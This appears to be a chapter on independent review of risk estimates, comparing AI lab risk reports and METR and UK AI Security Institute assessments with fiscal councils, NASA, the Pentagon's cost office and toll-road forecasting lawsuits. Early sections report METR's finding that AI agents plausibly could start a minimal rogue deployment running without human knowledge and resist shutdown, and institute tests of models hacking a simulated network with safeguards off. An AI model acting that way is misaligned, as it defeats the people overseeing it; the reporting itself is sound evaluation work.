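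Even a careful reviewer cannot learn from a private report what its writers do not know. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, automated filters that screen for dangerous use. METR had not reviewed the February sections on those weapons, but even if it had, it could have missed the gap unless it had tested the filter or examined the records of what the filter covered.

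### Making an estimate instead of reviewing one

In another project, METR made its own pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test its monitoring.

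METR examined whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, in which they would run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

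This approach has two advantages over reviewing a lab's report. The reviewer chooses the question, so a lab cannot steer attention towards the risks it finds easiest to dismiss. The reviewer can also compare several labs, and a lab that refuses to give information the others have provided will look secretive. METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

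Access still depended on the companies' consent. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, so it was about two months old when METR published it, and METR expected the risk to grow quickly. The progress report, which METR wrote for its supporters, calls the assessment the most rigorous independent one of catastrophic AI risk to date. Other researchers would be better judges of that claim.

### A government test of OpenAI's models

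OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, which did not help the launch team. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra and a newer version of the model. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that hacking ability had advanced rapidly since April. These results are consistent with OpenAI's rating, but success on one simulated network cannot show that Astra could break into many well-protected systems.

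Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under the test conditions is at least about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But those conditions were easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

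The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models could do, not the risk that remains with the safeguards on. OpenAI had reported that, in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The institute's tests did not check these figures, though a decision to release the model depends on them as well as on the rating.

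Outsiders can confirm high ratings much more easily than low ones. When OpenAI said that its model could do something dangerous, a tester could support the claim by watching the model do it. Anthropic said in February that its model could not do something, and the model's failure in a test might only mean that the testers had used poor tools or given up too soon. Low ratings also help a launch team, so outside reviewers need the most time and access to check them.

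### A checklist for judging an outside review

- Find the reviewer's separate judgments of the conclusion and the evidence. Agreement with the conclusion doesn't mean that the lab's method works.
- Ask whether the reviewer would have agreed on the lab's evidence alone. If outside evidence made the difference, check whether it existed before the launch.
- Establish whether the reviewer saw original material, such as individual survey answers and test records, or only the lab's summaries of it.
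- For a low rating, check that the method could have detected a high risk. A survey needs answers that distinguish 1 percent from 40 percent, and a test needs tasks that the model still fails.
- Look for corrections made in one direction, such as repeating only the tests with alarming results.
- Read the terms of publication. The reviewer should be free to announce the review before it starts, publish without the lab's permission and disclose any cut that affects a conclusion.
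- If the lab revised its report after seeing a draft review, read the reviewer's assessment of the original too.
- Compare the dates and models covered with what the lab is using now. A sound review of last spring's model may not apply to its successor.
- Find out what the reviewer would lose by publishing a harsh verdict. Even one who takes no money from the lab may need its permission to examine the next model.

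## Tying the forecast to the launch or funding decision

An accurate outside estimate changes nothing if it arrives too late or if the person approving the project can ignore it. METR's first review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, came too late to affect the launch. Governments and space agencies have more experience with this problem. Their rules range from requiring publication of the outside estimate to letting its author stop the project.

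Suppose a lab values a launch at 1 unit, and a serious accident would cause 40 units of harm, including harm to people outside the company. If p is the probability of the accident, the launch has an expected value of 1 − 40p, which is zero when p is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The launch team estimates the risk at 1 percent, so it expects a gain of 0.6 units and recommends launching. An outside forecaster agrees on everything else but estimates the risk at 5 percent, which implies a loss of 1 unit, and so recommends against launching.

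Averaging the two estimates can support either decision, depending on the method. Their ordinary average is 3 percent, which is too risky. Their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 2.2 percent, which is acceptable. A lab that plans to average estimates therefore has to choose the method before anyone sees the numbers. It also has to decide whose losses count. If it counted only its own losses, and these came to 10 units, the break-even risk would be 10 percent and launching would be worthwhile under either estimate.

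| Rule, from weak to strong | Effect on the disputed launch |
|---|---|
| Publish both estimates | The lab can launch on its own 1 percent, but customers and regulators see the 5 percent |
| Explain any departure | The lab can launch once a named executive explains in writing why 5 percent is wrong |
| Decide at a fixed percentile | If the team is 80 percent sure only that the risk is below 3 percent, a P80 rule stops the launch on the team's own figures |
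| Require the independent figure before approval | Nobody can approve the launch until the outsider has finished, but executives may still prefer 1 percent |
| Give the forecaster a veto | The forecaster can stop the launch until the risk falls |

### Fiscal councils

Finance ministries forecast growth and tax revenue to plan their budgets, and an optimistic forecast lets ministers spend more or tax less. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead, and the bias was larger during booms.

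Countries in the euro area, whose shared rules limit deficits, had more biased forecasts than the rest. A minister who must show that next year's deficit will stay under the limit can cut spending or raise the growth forecast, and raising the forecast is easier. A lab that sets a strict limit on risk but leaves the estimate to the launch team gives the team a similar choice between reducing the risk and lowering the estimate.

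Frankel found an exception in Chile, where panels of outside experts estimate trend growth and the long-run price of copper, and the government has to use their figures when it sets its spending. The government's forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. One country is weak evidence, but Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found in *Independent fiscal councils* that European countries with fiscal councils, independent bodies that examine a government's budget plans, also made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Governments that create a council may have been more careful to begin with, so the councils may not account for all of the improvement.

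Most fiscal councils cannot make governments use their forecasts. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, count only three, among 35 national councils in 29 countries, that produce the official forecast. These are in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. More often a council publishes an alternative forecast or comments on the government's. Spain has a version of the second rule in the table, under which public authorities must follow its fiscal council's recommendations or explain why they have not. The better forecasts that Beetsma and colleagues found therefore came mostly from countries with weak rules. This is encouraging for anyone who can get a lab to publish an outside estimate but cannot make the lab follow it.

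Curtice and colleagues also cite studies in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by a council, lowered government borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of that size across Britain's whole debt would save 37 to 55 billion pounds a year. These figures probably overstate the councils' effect, because the studies test rules and councils together and because countries with sound finances find it easier to adopt both.

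### NASA's confidence levels

Since 2009, NASA has tied the budgets of its large projects to a percentile. Analysts simulate a project many times, varying its costs and delays. The share of simulations that finish within both budget and schedule is called the joint confidence level. Under NASA's 2021 project rules, managers should normally budget projects costing more than $250 million at 70 percent. The official who approves a project can accept a lower level but must record the reasons.

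A joint confidence level is stricter than the same level applied separately to cost and schedule. If a project has an 80 percent chance of staying within budget and an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, and the two are unrelated, it has only a 64 percent chance of doing both. In practice, late projects also tend to go over budget, so the true figure would fall between 64 and 80 percent.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2025 that 30 of 53 major NASA projects, or 57 percent, had kept their development costs less than 15 percent over the baseline. If every baseline had really had a 70 percent chance of covering the project's development costs, more than 70 percent of projects should have stayed under that limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because some projects set their baselines before the policy began, but it suggests that many estimates were still too low.

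One likely reason is that the project team usually builds the simulation itself, although an independent board reviews it. A team that needs a lower budget can get one by narrowing the range of costs it considers possible, without changing the percentile. The launch team in the example could likewise narrow its range of risk estimates until it was 80 percent sure that the risk was below 2 percent, and the launch would pass.

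The percentile doesn't limit how large the worst overruns can get, just as a data centre's P80 budget doesn't. In July 2026 GAO found that only three of 18 NASA projects in development had overrun their budgets in the past year. Those overruns totalled 501 million dollars, and the Orion crew capsule accounted for over half of that.

Some of NASA's largest commitments have no estimate to apply a percentile to. According to GAO, the agency has taken no steps towards a life-cycle cost estimate for the Artemis III mission. NASA also cut its civil service workforce by nearly 22 percent in 2025, which GAO reports has affected 25 of 36 projects.

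### The Pentagon's cost office

US law sets a stronger condition for weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, officials may not approve the development or production of a major weapon until they have considered an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost. The Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) must make or approve that estimate. The president chooses CAPE's director with the Senate's consent. According to PolicyRisk's *Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation*, the director can speak to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. Another section of the Code lets the director join discussions of any gap between the independent estimate and the armed service's own, and comment on weak methods.

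Officials only have to consider the estimate and can still choose the service's figure. Even so, this condition is stricter than the one at OpenAI, where the chief executive can decide on a launch without the Safety Advisory Group taking part.

Evidence on the accuracy of the Pentagon's independent estimates is incomplete. In 2006, IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, set out to check the estimates for 63 systems that had passed a major review between 1985 and 1998, but it could find the records it needed for only 25. The independent estimates were reasonably accurate for 18 of those, while some of the other seven were far too high and some far too low. That is better than the one-sided errors in public works, though data on the 38 missing systems could change the pattern.

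Congress created CAPE in 2009. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) compares results before and after. The median gap between the independent estimates and the military services' own fell from 6.9 to 2.1 percent. Cost overruns large enough that the Pentagon had to report them to Congress fell from 6.25 to 2.27 a year. Median cost growth was 27 percent among programmes that entered development in the ten years before the law and 3 percent among those that entered in the ten years after it.

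These figures probably overstate how much the office has helped. The gap between the two sides' estimates could have shrunk because the services learned from CAPE or because CAPE moved towards the services. The newer programmes had also had less time to go over budget. A weapon that entered development in 2018 had been in development for only about four years when the Pentagon wrote its report, whereas one from 2000 had been there for more than twenty. The Pentagon was also writing in response to a congressional committee that had questioned the office's value. The improvement may be real, but a fair comparison would measure old and new programmes at the same age.

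In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have abolished CAPE, according to CRS's *FY2024 NDAA* (2023), a briefing by Congress's research service. The White House opposed this, and CRS's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) reports that the final act kept the office and funded it at the requested level. CRS also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that CAPE, which had 157 staff, had too few people and too little data.

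Congress took a different approach in the same act and ordered the Pentagon to set up a separate team to challenge CAPE's methods. By September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*. Payne, then the nominee to direct CAPE, conceded that others often saw the office as exceeding its mission. He promised to return it to its core work and said it advises and does not make decisions.

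Other proposals would have kept the office but weakened its estimates. The unsigned *Analysis of Section 203 of the Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense Act* describes a Senate bill that would have required CAPE to get a Pentagon board's agreement on its cost estimates. The board could have withheld agreement until it got an estimate it wanted. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

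Congress has also narrowed the law. As of January 2024, the text on FindLaw also required an independent estimate before the earlier phase when engineers are still working on the technology. The newer text requires one only before development and production, and by then a weapon has contractors, a budget line and supporters in Congress.

A department can weaken an independent office without abolishing it, as the Pentagon has done with its weapons testing office. The office lost many of its staff in 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that those who remained had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing the office's test reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money.

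### Britain's official forecaster

In Britain, the independent forecast replaces the sponsor's. The chancellor decides on taxes and spending, but the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the results, and its forecast determines whether the government is meeting its own fiscal rules. The Treasury used to make these forecasts, and critics suspected it of starting from the result ministers wanted. The OBR now has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, according to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament. The committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of any of the three people who sign the forecast.

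The OBR starts work well before the decision, so a chancellor learns of a shortfall while there is still time to change the plan. For the October 2026 Budget, it gave the incoming chancellor a first assessment on July 20. On September 8 it completed its economic forecast, which did not yet include any new measures. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) explains that the government must normally give it ten weeks' notice of a Budget.

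In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced about 45 billion pounds of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. Investors had other reasons to worry, such as the size of the cuts, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the missing forecast. Chancellors could skip the forecast until 2024, when Parliament responded with a law that requires an OBR assessment of any sufficiently large package and lets the OBR start one itself if the Treasury doesn't ask.

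Independence has not made the OBR's forecasts accurate. In March 2024 it expected the government to borrow 87 billion pounds in the coming financial year, and the government borrowed 152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the miss to stubborn inflation, higher interest rates and a new government's decision to spend more. The OBR has to assume ministers will stick to their stated policy. An estimate of a model's risk similarly depends on the safeguards the lab has promised, so the lab needs a new estimate if it removes a safeguard.

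Errors of that size are awkward when a decision depends on a narrow margin. In the October forecast, which Hall-Strutt (2026) summarises in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, the government meets its main fiscal rule by a margin that is small compared with the risks. Davies (2026) argues in *headroom on the headroom* that this margin swings almost at random from one forecast to the next, and that governments respond by wastefully stopping and starting public investment. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames chancellors for leaving such a small margin.

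A lab with a limit of 2.5 percent would have the same difficulty if the outside estimate moved from 2.4 to 2.6 percent between drafts, because that small change would turn an approved launch into a forbidden one. The lab could reduce the problem by responding in steps, for instance by releasing the model to a few customers when the estimate is close to the limit.

Richard Hughes, chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to one of its reports. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, Jonathan Haskel. The OBR's budget still comes out of the Treasury's allocation, so the department whose plans it judges can limit its funding. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected calls to change the OBR's independence or position, according to its report *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026).

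### Challenger, Columbia and the veto

CAPE and the OBR can embarrass a decision maker but cannot stop a project. The history of the space shuttle shows why someone might want a forecaster to have the power to stop one.

Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers gave the lowest. At odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

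Feynman quoted a NASA document that presented a goal as an estimate: because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A safety officer at the launch range had instead estimated the risk from the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24, and the officer's figures suggested that special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

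Some engineers were more pessimistic than others. NASA's own engineers put the risk of failure for the main engines alone at 1 in 300, while engineers at the company that made the engines, who had a product to defend, put it at 1 in 10,000.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster rocket manufacturer, advised NASA to wait because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected. A Thiokol executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' concerns. A rule requiring those officials to read the engineers' estimate before approving the launch might have been enough to stop it, even without giving the engineers a veto.

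NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing during launch. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements and decide on every waiver, but have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one and later revised it. Under the 2021 rules, a project manager needs the agreement of engineering and safety officials to accept a safety risk, and either side can appeal up to the head of the agency.

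The arrangement was tested early, in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because of the danger from foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. The two officials did not press their objection, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence of whether the risk was worth taking. The officials' veto did not stop the launch, but in effect it obliged Griffin to explain his decision, and he gave his reasons publicly and took responsibility.

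In 2024 NASA overrode a sponsor in the other direction. Boeing believed its Starliner capsule could safely carry its two astronauts home, but NASA brought the capsule back empty and left them on the space station to wait for another craft. The capsule landed without trouble. Again, one outcome cannot show who had the better estimate, and nobody can tell whether NASA would have made the same choice under its old structure.

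A full veto gives a previously neutral forecaster a stake in refusing launches. In the AI example, stopping the launch forgoes 0.6 units if the launch team is right, and going ahead loses 1 unit if the forecaster is right. The lab should therefore stop if it gives the forecaster more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right. A forecaster with a veto may not reason this way, because people will blame the forecaster for an accident but give no credit for a successful launch. This makes it tempting to refuse even when the risk of an accident is 2 percent, at which the launch is still worth 0.2 units.

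The power to delay a launch is often more useful than the power to cancel it. Suppose extra safeguards would reduce the launch's benefit by 0.3 units and remove 70 percent of the risk. The forecaster estimates that the launch would lose 1 unit without the safeguards and gain 0.1 with them. The launch team estimates a gain of 0.6 without them and 0.58 with them. Since the team expects to give up only 0.02 units, the two sides can agree on the safeguards without agreeing on the risk. A forecaster who can delay the launch for a month gives the team a reason to look for such a deal.

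### How the rules fail

Any of these rules can remain in force even as the forecast loses its influence on the decision. The easiest failure to detect is an estimate that arrives after the commitment, which anyone can check by comparing the date of the estimate with the date of the first promise that would be expensive to break. Congress made this failure more likely in weapons programs when it stopped requiring an estimate for the earlier phase.

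Repeated waivers are another sign. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged a seal on a shuttle booster, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. A manager then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. Each safe return was weak evidence of safety, though it seemed to justify the next waiver. The chance of six successes in a row is about 74 percent if each launch carries a 5 percent risk, and 94 percent if the risk is 1 percent. Six safe launches raise the odds that the lower risk figure is right, rather than the higher one, by a factor of only about 1.3. A lab that allows waivers could make each one expire after a single launch and require a more senior person to sign the next.

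People can also avoid an unwelcome answer by narrowing the question. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had come to treat foam damage mainly as a maintenance problem, so engineers studied how long repairs would take. When foam struck a booster in October 2002, managers ordered an analysis but let the deadline slip until after Columbia was due to land. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

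A launch team could lower the forecaster's 5 percent estimate by changing the question. The original question might be whether the model will help someone cause a disaster within a year. If the team changes it to whether the model can plan the attack alone, with no extra tools and in a single attempt, the forecaster may honestly answer 1 percent. The model is no safer, and the 40-unit loss still applies to the original question. The forecaster should therefore keep the original question, answer it alongside any later version and publish both.

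The last failure is that managers may feel an outsider who supplies the number has also made the choice. British politicians of several parties have accused the OBR of policing government policy. A parliamentary committee called this misguided in April 2026, pointing out that ministers are free to disagree with the OBR's assessment and set policy accordingly. Wired-Gov's notice of the committee's report, *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*, calls the OBR a referee. In the AI example, the forecaster estimates only p. Somebody else decided that the launch was worth 1 unit, that an accident would do 40 units of harm and that strangers should bear a 2.5 percent risk of it. The executive who approves the launch should have to sign a statement of those three judgments, because no forecaster can make them.

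## Rewarding accurate forecasters and penalising false ones

When an outside estimate can delay a launch, people who want the launch have a reason to influence the forecaster. Flyvbjerg and Bester propose giving forecasters skin in the game, so that they earn more when they are right and suffer when they are wrong. A modest bonus can keep a forecaster honest if they have nothing else to gain, but bonuses rarely work on a forecaster with a stake in approval, because the bonus would have to be enormous.

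### The price of a false report

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

Suppose a lab pays a bonus of B × (1 – Brier score). A perfect forecast earns B, and a forecast that was certain and wrong earns nothing. If the forecaster believes the risk is q and reports r, the expected score is

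q(1 – r)² + (1 – q)r² = q(1 – q) + (r – q)²

The forecaster's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q. So the forecaster expects the largest bonus when they report the risk they actually believe. Statisticians call any formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

A false report raises a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, by the square of the difference between the report and the forecaster's belief. Suppose the forecaster believes the risk is 30 percent, but the lab will approve the launch only if the report is 10 percent or less. The expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 10 percent. If the forecaster's bonus falls by B dollars for each point of score, misreporting costs 0.04 × B on average. If approval is worth G dollars to the forecaster, honest reporting earns more only when B is more than 25 times G.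 For a forecaster whose shares would gain 40,000 dollars from the launch, B would have to be more than 1 million dollars for a single forecast.

Smaller lies lose the forecaster even less, because the penalty depends on the square of the distance between the forecaster's belief and the report. A forecaster who believes the risk is 12 percent and reports 10 loses 0.0004 × B, so B must be 2,500 times the gain from lying. If the forecaster believes 2 percent and reports 1, B must be 10,000 times the gain. Disputes over the risk of a serious accident are likely to be about percentages this small.

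The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises errors in small probabilities more heavily. The forecaster pays –ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Reporting a 2 percent risk as 1 percent raises the expected penalty by about 0.0039 units, so each unit must be worth about 256 times the gain from approval to offset that gain. But an honest forecaster who had reported 2 percent would then owe roughly 1,000 times the gain if the accident happened, which few people would agree to and even fewer could pay.

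All these calculations assume that the lab learns the outcome whatever it decides. It usually can when the question is how a model will score on a test. But if a high estimate of accident risk stops a launch, there is no outcome to grade. The lab could pay the forecaster a fixed sum for a cancelled launch. If it cancels launches when the estimated risk is above 10 percent, that sum should be 0.91 × B + G, which is what a forecaster who believed the risk was exactly 10 percent would expect to get from the launch. A forecaster who believed the risk was higher would then do better by saying so. But every estimate above 10 percent would earn the same, so the forecaster would have no reason to distinguish 15 percent from 60. The lab would also have to know G, which it can't look up because G includes things like the value of a friendship with the launch team or the hope of a job.

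Removing the forecaster's stake is much cheaper. If G is zero, any accuracy bonus makes an honest forecast the best strategy, and the bonus's size matters only as a reward for effort. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses came after the factories had lost the power to choose and pay their auditors.

A lab should also pay forecasters for their own scores, not for beating each other. Suppose ten people all believe a risk is 30 percent and compete for one prize. If everyone is honest, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them reports zero while the rest report 30 percent, that person wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70 percent of the time.

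### How much evidence justifies dismissal

One bad outcome can be strong evidence against a forecaster who called it very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a large shortfall at 5 percent, as the A-Train's sponsors did, when the record of similar projects suggests 80 percent. A shortfall is 16 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. If an employer had assumed that one forecaster in ten was this badly wrong, a shortfall should raise that probability to 64 percent for this forecaster. That is enough to justify an inquiry, but there is still more than one chance in three that the forecaster was unlucky. A second shortfall would raise the probability to about 97 percent if the projects were unrelated, but two toll roads that failed in the same recession should count as little more than one shortfall.

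An accident says far less about a forecaster who had to estimate a small risk. If the forecaster reports 1 percent and the true risk is 2 percent, an accident is only twice as likely as it would be if the report were right. The same employer would move from a 10 percent suspicion to 18 percent. To do better, the employer needs many launches. With a stated risk p₀ and a true risk p₁, the usual approximation for the number is

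n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 – p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 – p₁))) / (p₁ – p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of dismissing an accurate forecaster to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of catching an inaccurate one. Distinguishing a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk requires an n of about 800 launches. A lab with four launches a year would take 200 years to reach that number, and would have about 16 accidents in that time if the risk were 2 percent.

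By the same formula, only about 20 forecasts are needed to detect that events a forecaster rates at 10 percent actually happen 30 percent of the time. A lab can therefore test its forecasters on more common events, such as missed deadlines, budget overruns or an outside tester getting past a safeguard within a week. Someone who predicts these well may still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe, but a forecaster who is repeatedly too optimistic about them is a poor choice to estimate rarer dangers.

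A lab with many forecasters has to allow for accurate ones failing a test by bad luck. If the test fails an accurate forecaster 5 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 accurate forecasters will fail. When someone fails, the lab should examine their methods before deciding whether to dismiss them. It doesn't need a statistical test to penalise someone who hid data or changed a figure at the sponsor's request.

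Forecasters also adjust their estimates in advance to avoid failing the test. Suppose the cost of a project follows a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A forecaster who would be fired for any overrun might submit 147, which has a 99 percent chance of being enough. A lab that valued the project at 130 would then reject it, although it would probably have been worth building.

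The lab can discourage such padding by charging for errors in both directions. To get a P80 estimate, it could deduct 4 cents from the forecaster's bonus for every dollar by which the cost exceeds the estimate, and 1 cent for every dollar by which it falls below. Let F be the probability that the cost does not exceed the estimate. Adding a dollar to the estimate saves the forecaster 4 cents with probability 1 – F and costs 1 cent with probability F. The expected saving equals the expected loss when 4(1 – F) = F, so F is 0.8 and the best estimate is about 117.

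Padding is harder to discourage when the estimate is a small probability. A forecaster who believes a risk is 1 percent but reports 5 percent to avoid blame loses, on average, only 0.0016 of the Brier bonus scale.

### The lowest of ten honest estimates

An employer who looks only at the projects that went ahead can misjudge an honest forecaster. In the earlier example, where each project cost 100, the lowest of ten honest estimates averaged about 69. The estimates followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the lowest of ten draws from a normal curve averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean (100 − 1.54 × 20 ≈ 69).

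If an honest forecaster estimates the costs of ten projects that will actually cost the same, each estimate may be independently as likely to be too high as too low. If the sponsor always approves the project with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be too high only when all ten are, which happens once in 1,024 times. An employer who checked only the approved projects would find almost nothing but underestimates and might well conclude that the forecaster was lying. The same arithmetic applies if ten honest firms each estimate the cost of one project and the sponsor hires the cheapest.

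Real projects differ in cost, so a project with a low estimate usually does cost less than average. If the true costs also have a standard deviation of 20 around 100, the lowest estimate averages about 56 and the project behind it costs about 78, so half of the apparent saving is real. A sponsor who knew both standard deviations could correct for this by moving every estimate halfway back towards 100 before choosing.

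A fair review of the forecaster would include all ten estimates, whose errors average zero. This is rarely possible for bridges, because nobody learns what the nine unbuilt ones would have cost. An AI lab has an advantage because it can measure what a model can do even if it decides not to release it.

The same selection effect occurs when companies bid for the right to run toll roads. The bidder that expects the most traffic can offer the most money, so the winning forecast tends to be too high even if every bidder's forecaster is honest.

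### The Brisbane tunnels

In Australia, investors and creditors have sued forecasters over their errors. RiverCity Motorway, the owner of Brisbane's Clem7 road tunnel, raised 690 million Australian dollars from investors in 2006 with the help of traffic forecasts by the engineering firm AECOM. The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports that the offer document predicted about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening. The tunnel opened in 2010 and averaged 24,000 vehicles a day in its first six months of tolls.

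RiverCity went into receivership in February 2011. The tunnel had cost about 3 billion Australian dollars to build and sold in 2013 for 618 million, according to InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. AECOM settled with the creditors for 280 million. According to Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015), no private operator of a failed toll road had brought such a case in Australia before.

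About 700 investors sued separately in 2012. Their law firm, Maurice Blackburn, obtained a settlement of 121 million Australian dollars, including legal costs, from AECOM and two other defendants. Nobody admitted fault. The Federal Court approved the settlement in August 2016, ten years after the investors bought in.

The company funding the investors' case made the more serious allegation that AECOM had given Brisbane's city council a forecast half as high as the one in the offer document, less than 18 months earlier. If that is true, somebody should have explained the difference to investors. But the funder stood to gain from the case, the settlement left the claim untested, and the two forecasts may have used different assumptions. Even the lower forecast, at 50,000, would have been twice the actual traffic, so deliberate inflation could account for only part of the error.

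Arup, the firm that had reviewed Edinburgh's tram estimate, forecast traffic for Brisbane's Airport Link tunnel, which went into receivership in early 2013. The receivers sued Arup for 2.2 billion Australian dollars. According to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*, the model assumed that drivers would prefer the toll road because payment was electronic. Under cross-examination, Arup's former lead forecaster agreed that this assumption was "totally and utterly absurd". Arup then settled for an undisclosed amount, which the Australian press put at more than 100 million dollars.

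All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the forecasts were negligent or misleading. A firm may settle because it is at fault or because a trial would cost more, so the forecaster's admission about Airport Link is much better evidence of a bad forecast than any of the payments.

The payments also depended on what the firms could afford. The engineering magazine ENR cites an account in which the receivers settled because a judgment might have bankrupted Arup and left them with less. Arup's Australian business had annual revenue of about US$245 million, and the claim was more than six times that. A penalty larger than a forecaster's total wealth deters no more than one equal to it. For an AI disaster, the gap between the harm and the forecaster's wealth would be much wider.

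The threat of a lawsuit may also push forecasters away from models that an outside reviewer can check. Raymond Tillman, a traffic forecasting consultant, told ENR that a "more clever" analyst could have chosen a method that left only the analyst's judgment open to attack. He thought this defence might have worked, since errors of judgment are part of the business. A forecaster who fears being sued therefore has a reason to avoid explicit models, whose assumptions a rival expert can take apart.

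Some firms responded by leaving the business. AECOM decided to stop forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia, according to InfraPPP World's unnamed sources, and ENR reports that it largely left the field. An executive at another design firm wondered whether the work was becoming uninsurable. A firm that charges $2 million for a forecast and has a 3 percent chance of paying a $280 million settlement has an expected loss of $8.4 million. A more careful firm with a 1 percent chance would still expect to lose $2.8 million, more than its fee, so lawsuits on this scale can drive out good forecasters along with bad ones.

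AI labs would feel that loss sooner than road builders, because few people without ties to a lab can estimate dangerous capabilities. A contract could cap a forecaster's liability for honest mistakes at the fee, but leave it unlimited for hiding evidence or reporting a figure the forecaster did not believe. The cap should also cover pessimistic errors, though these rarely reach court because an investor who rejected a profitable road over a gloomy forecast has no failed investment to sue over.

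### Company forecasts in US law

American law is more lenient with companies that already sell shares to the public. Since 1995 a safe harbour has protected many of their forecasts from private lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers projections of revenue, profit and capital spending, and management's plans for products. It also protects an outside reviewer hired to speak on the company's behalf.

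A company can qualify in two main ways. It can label the statement as a forecast and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Without such warnings, it is still protected unless the plaintiff proves that whoever made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. A chief executive who sincerely but foolishly expects revenue to triple is therefore protected, so the law can punish strategic misrepresentation but not optimism bias.

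Since either route is enough, the wording seems to protect even a forecast that executives did not believe, if the warnings were good enough. The safe harbour applies only to private suits, so the SEC can still bring its own case. The section also creates no duty to update a forecast that has become outdated.

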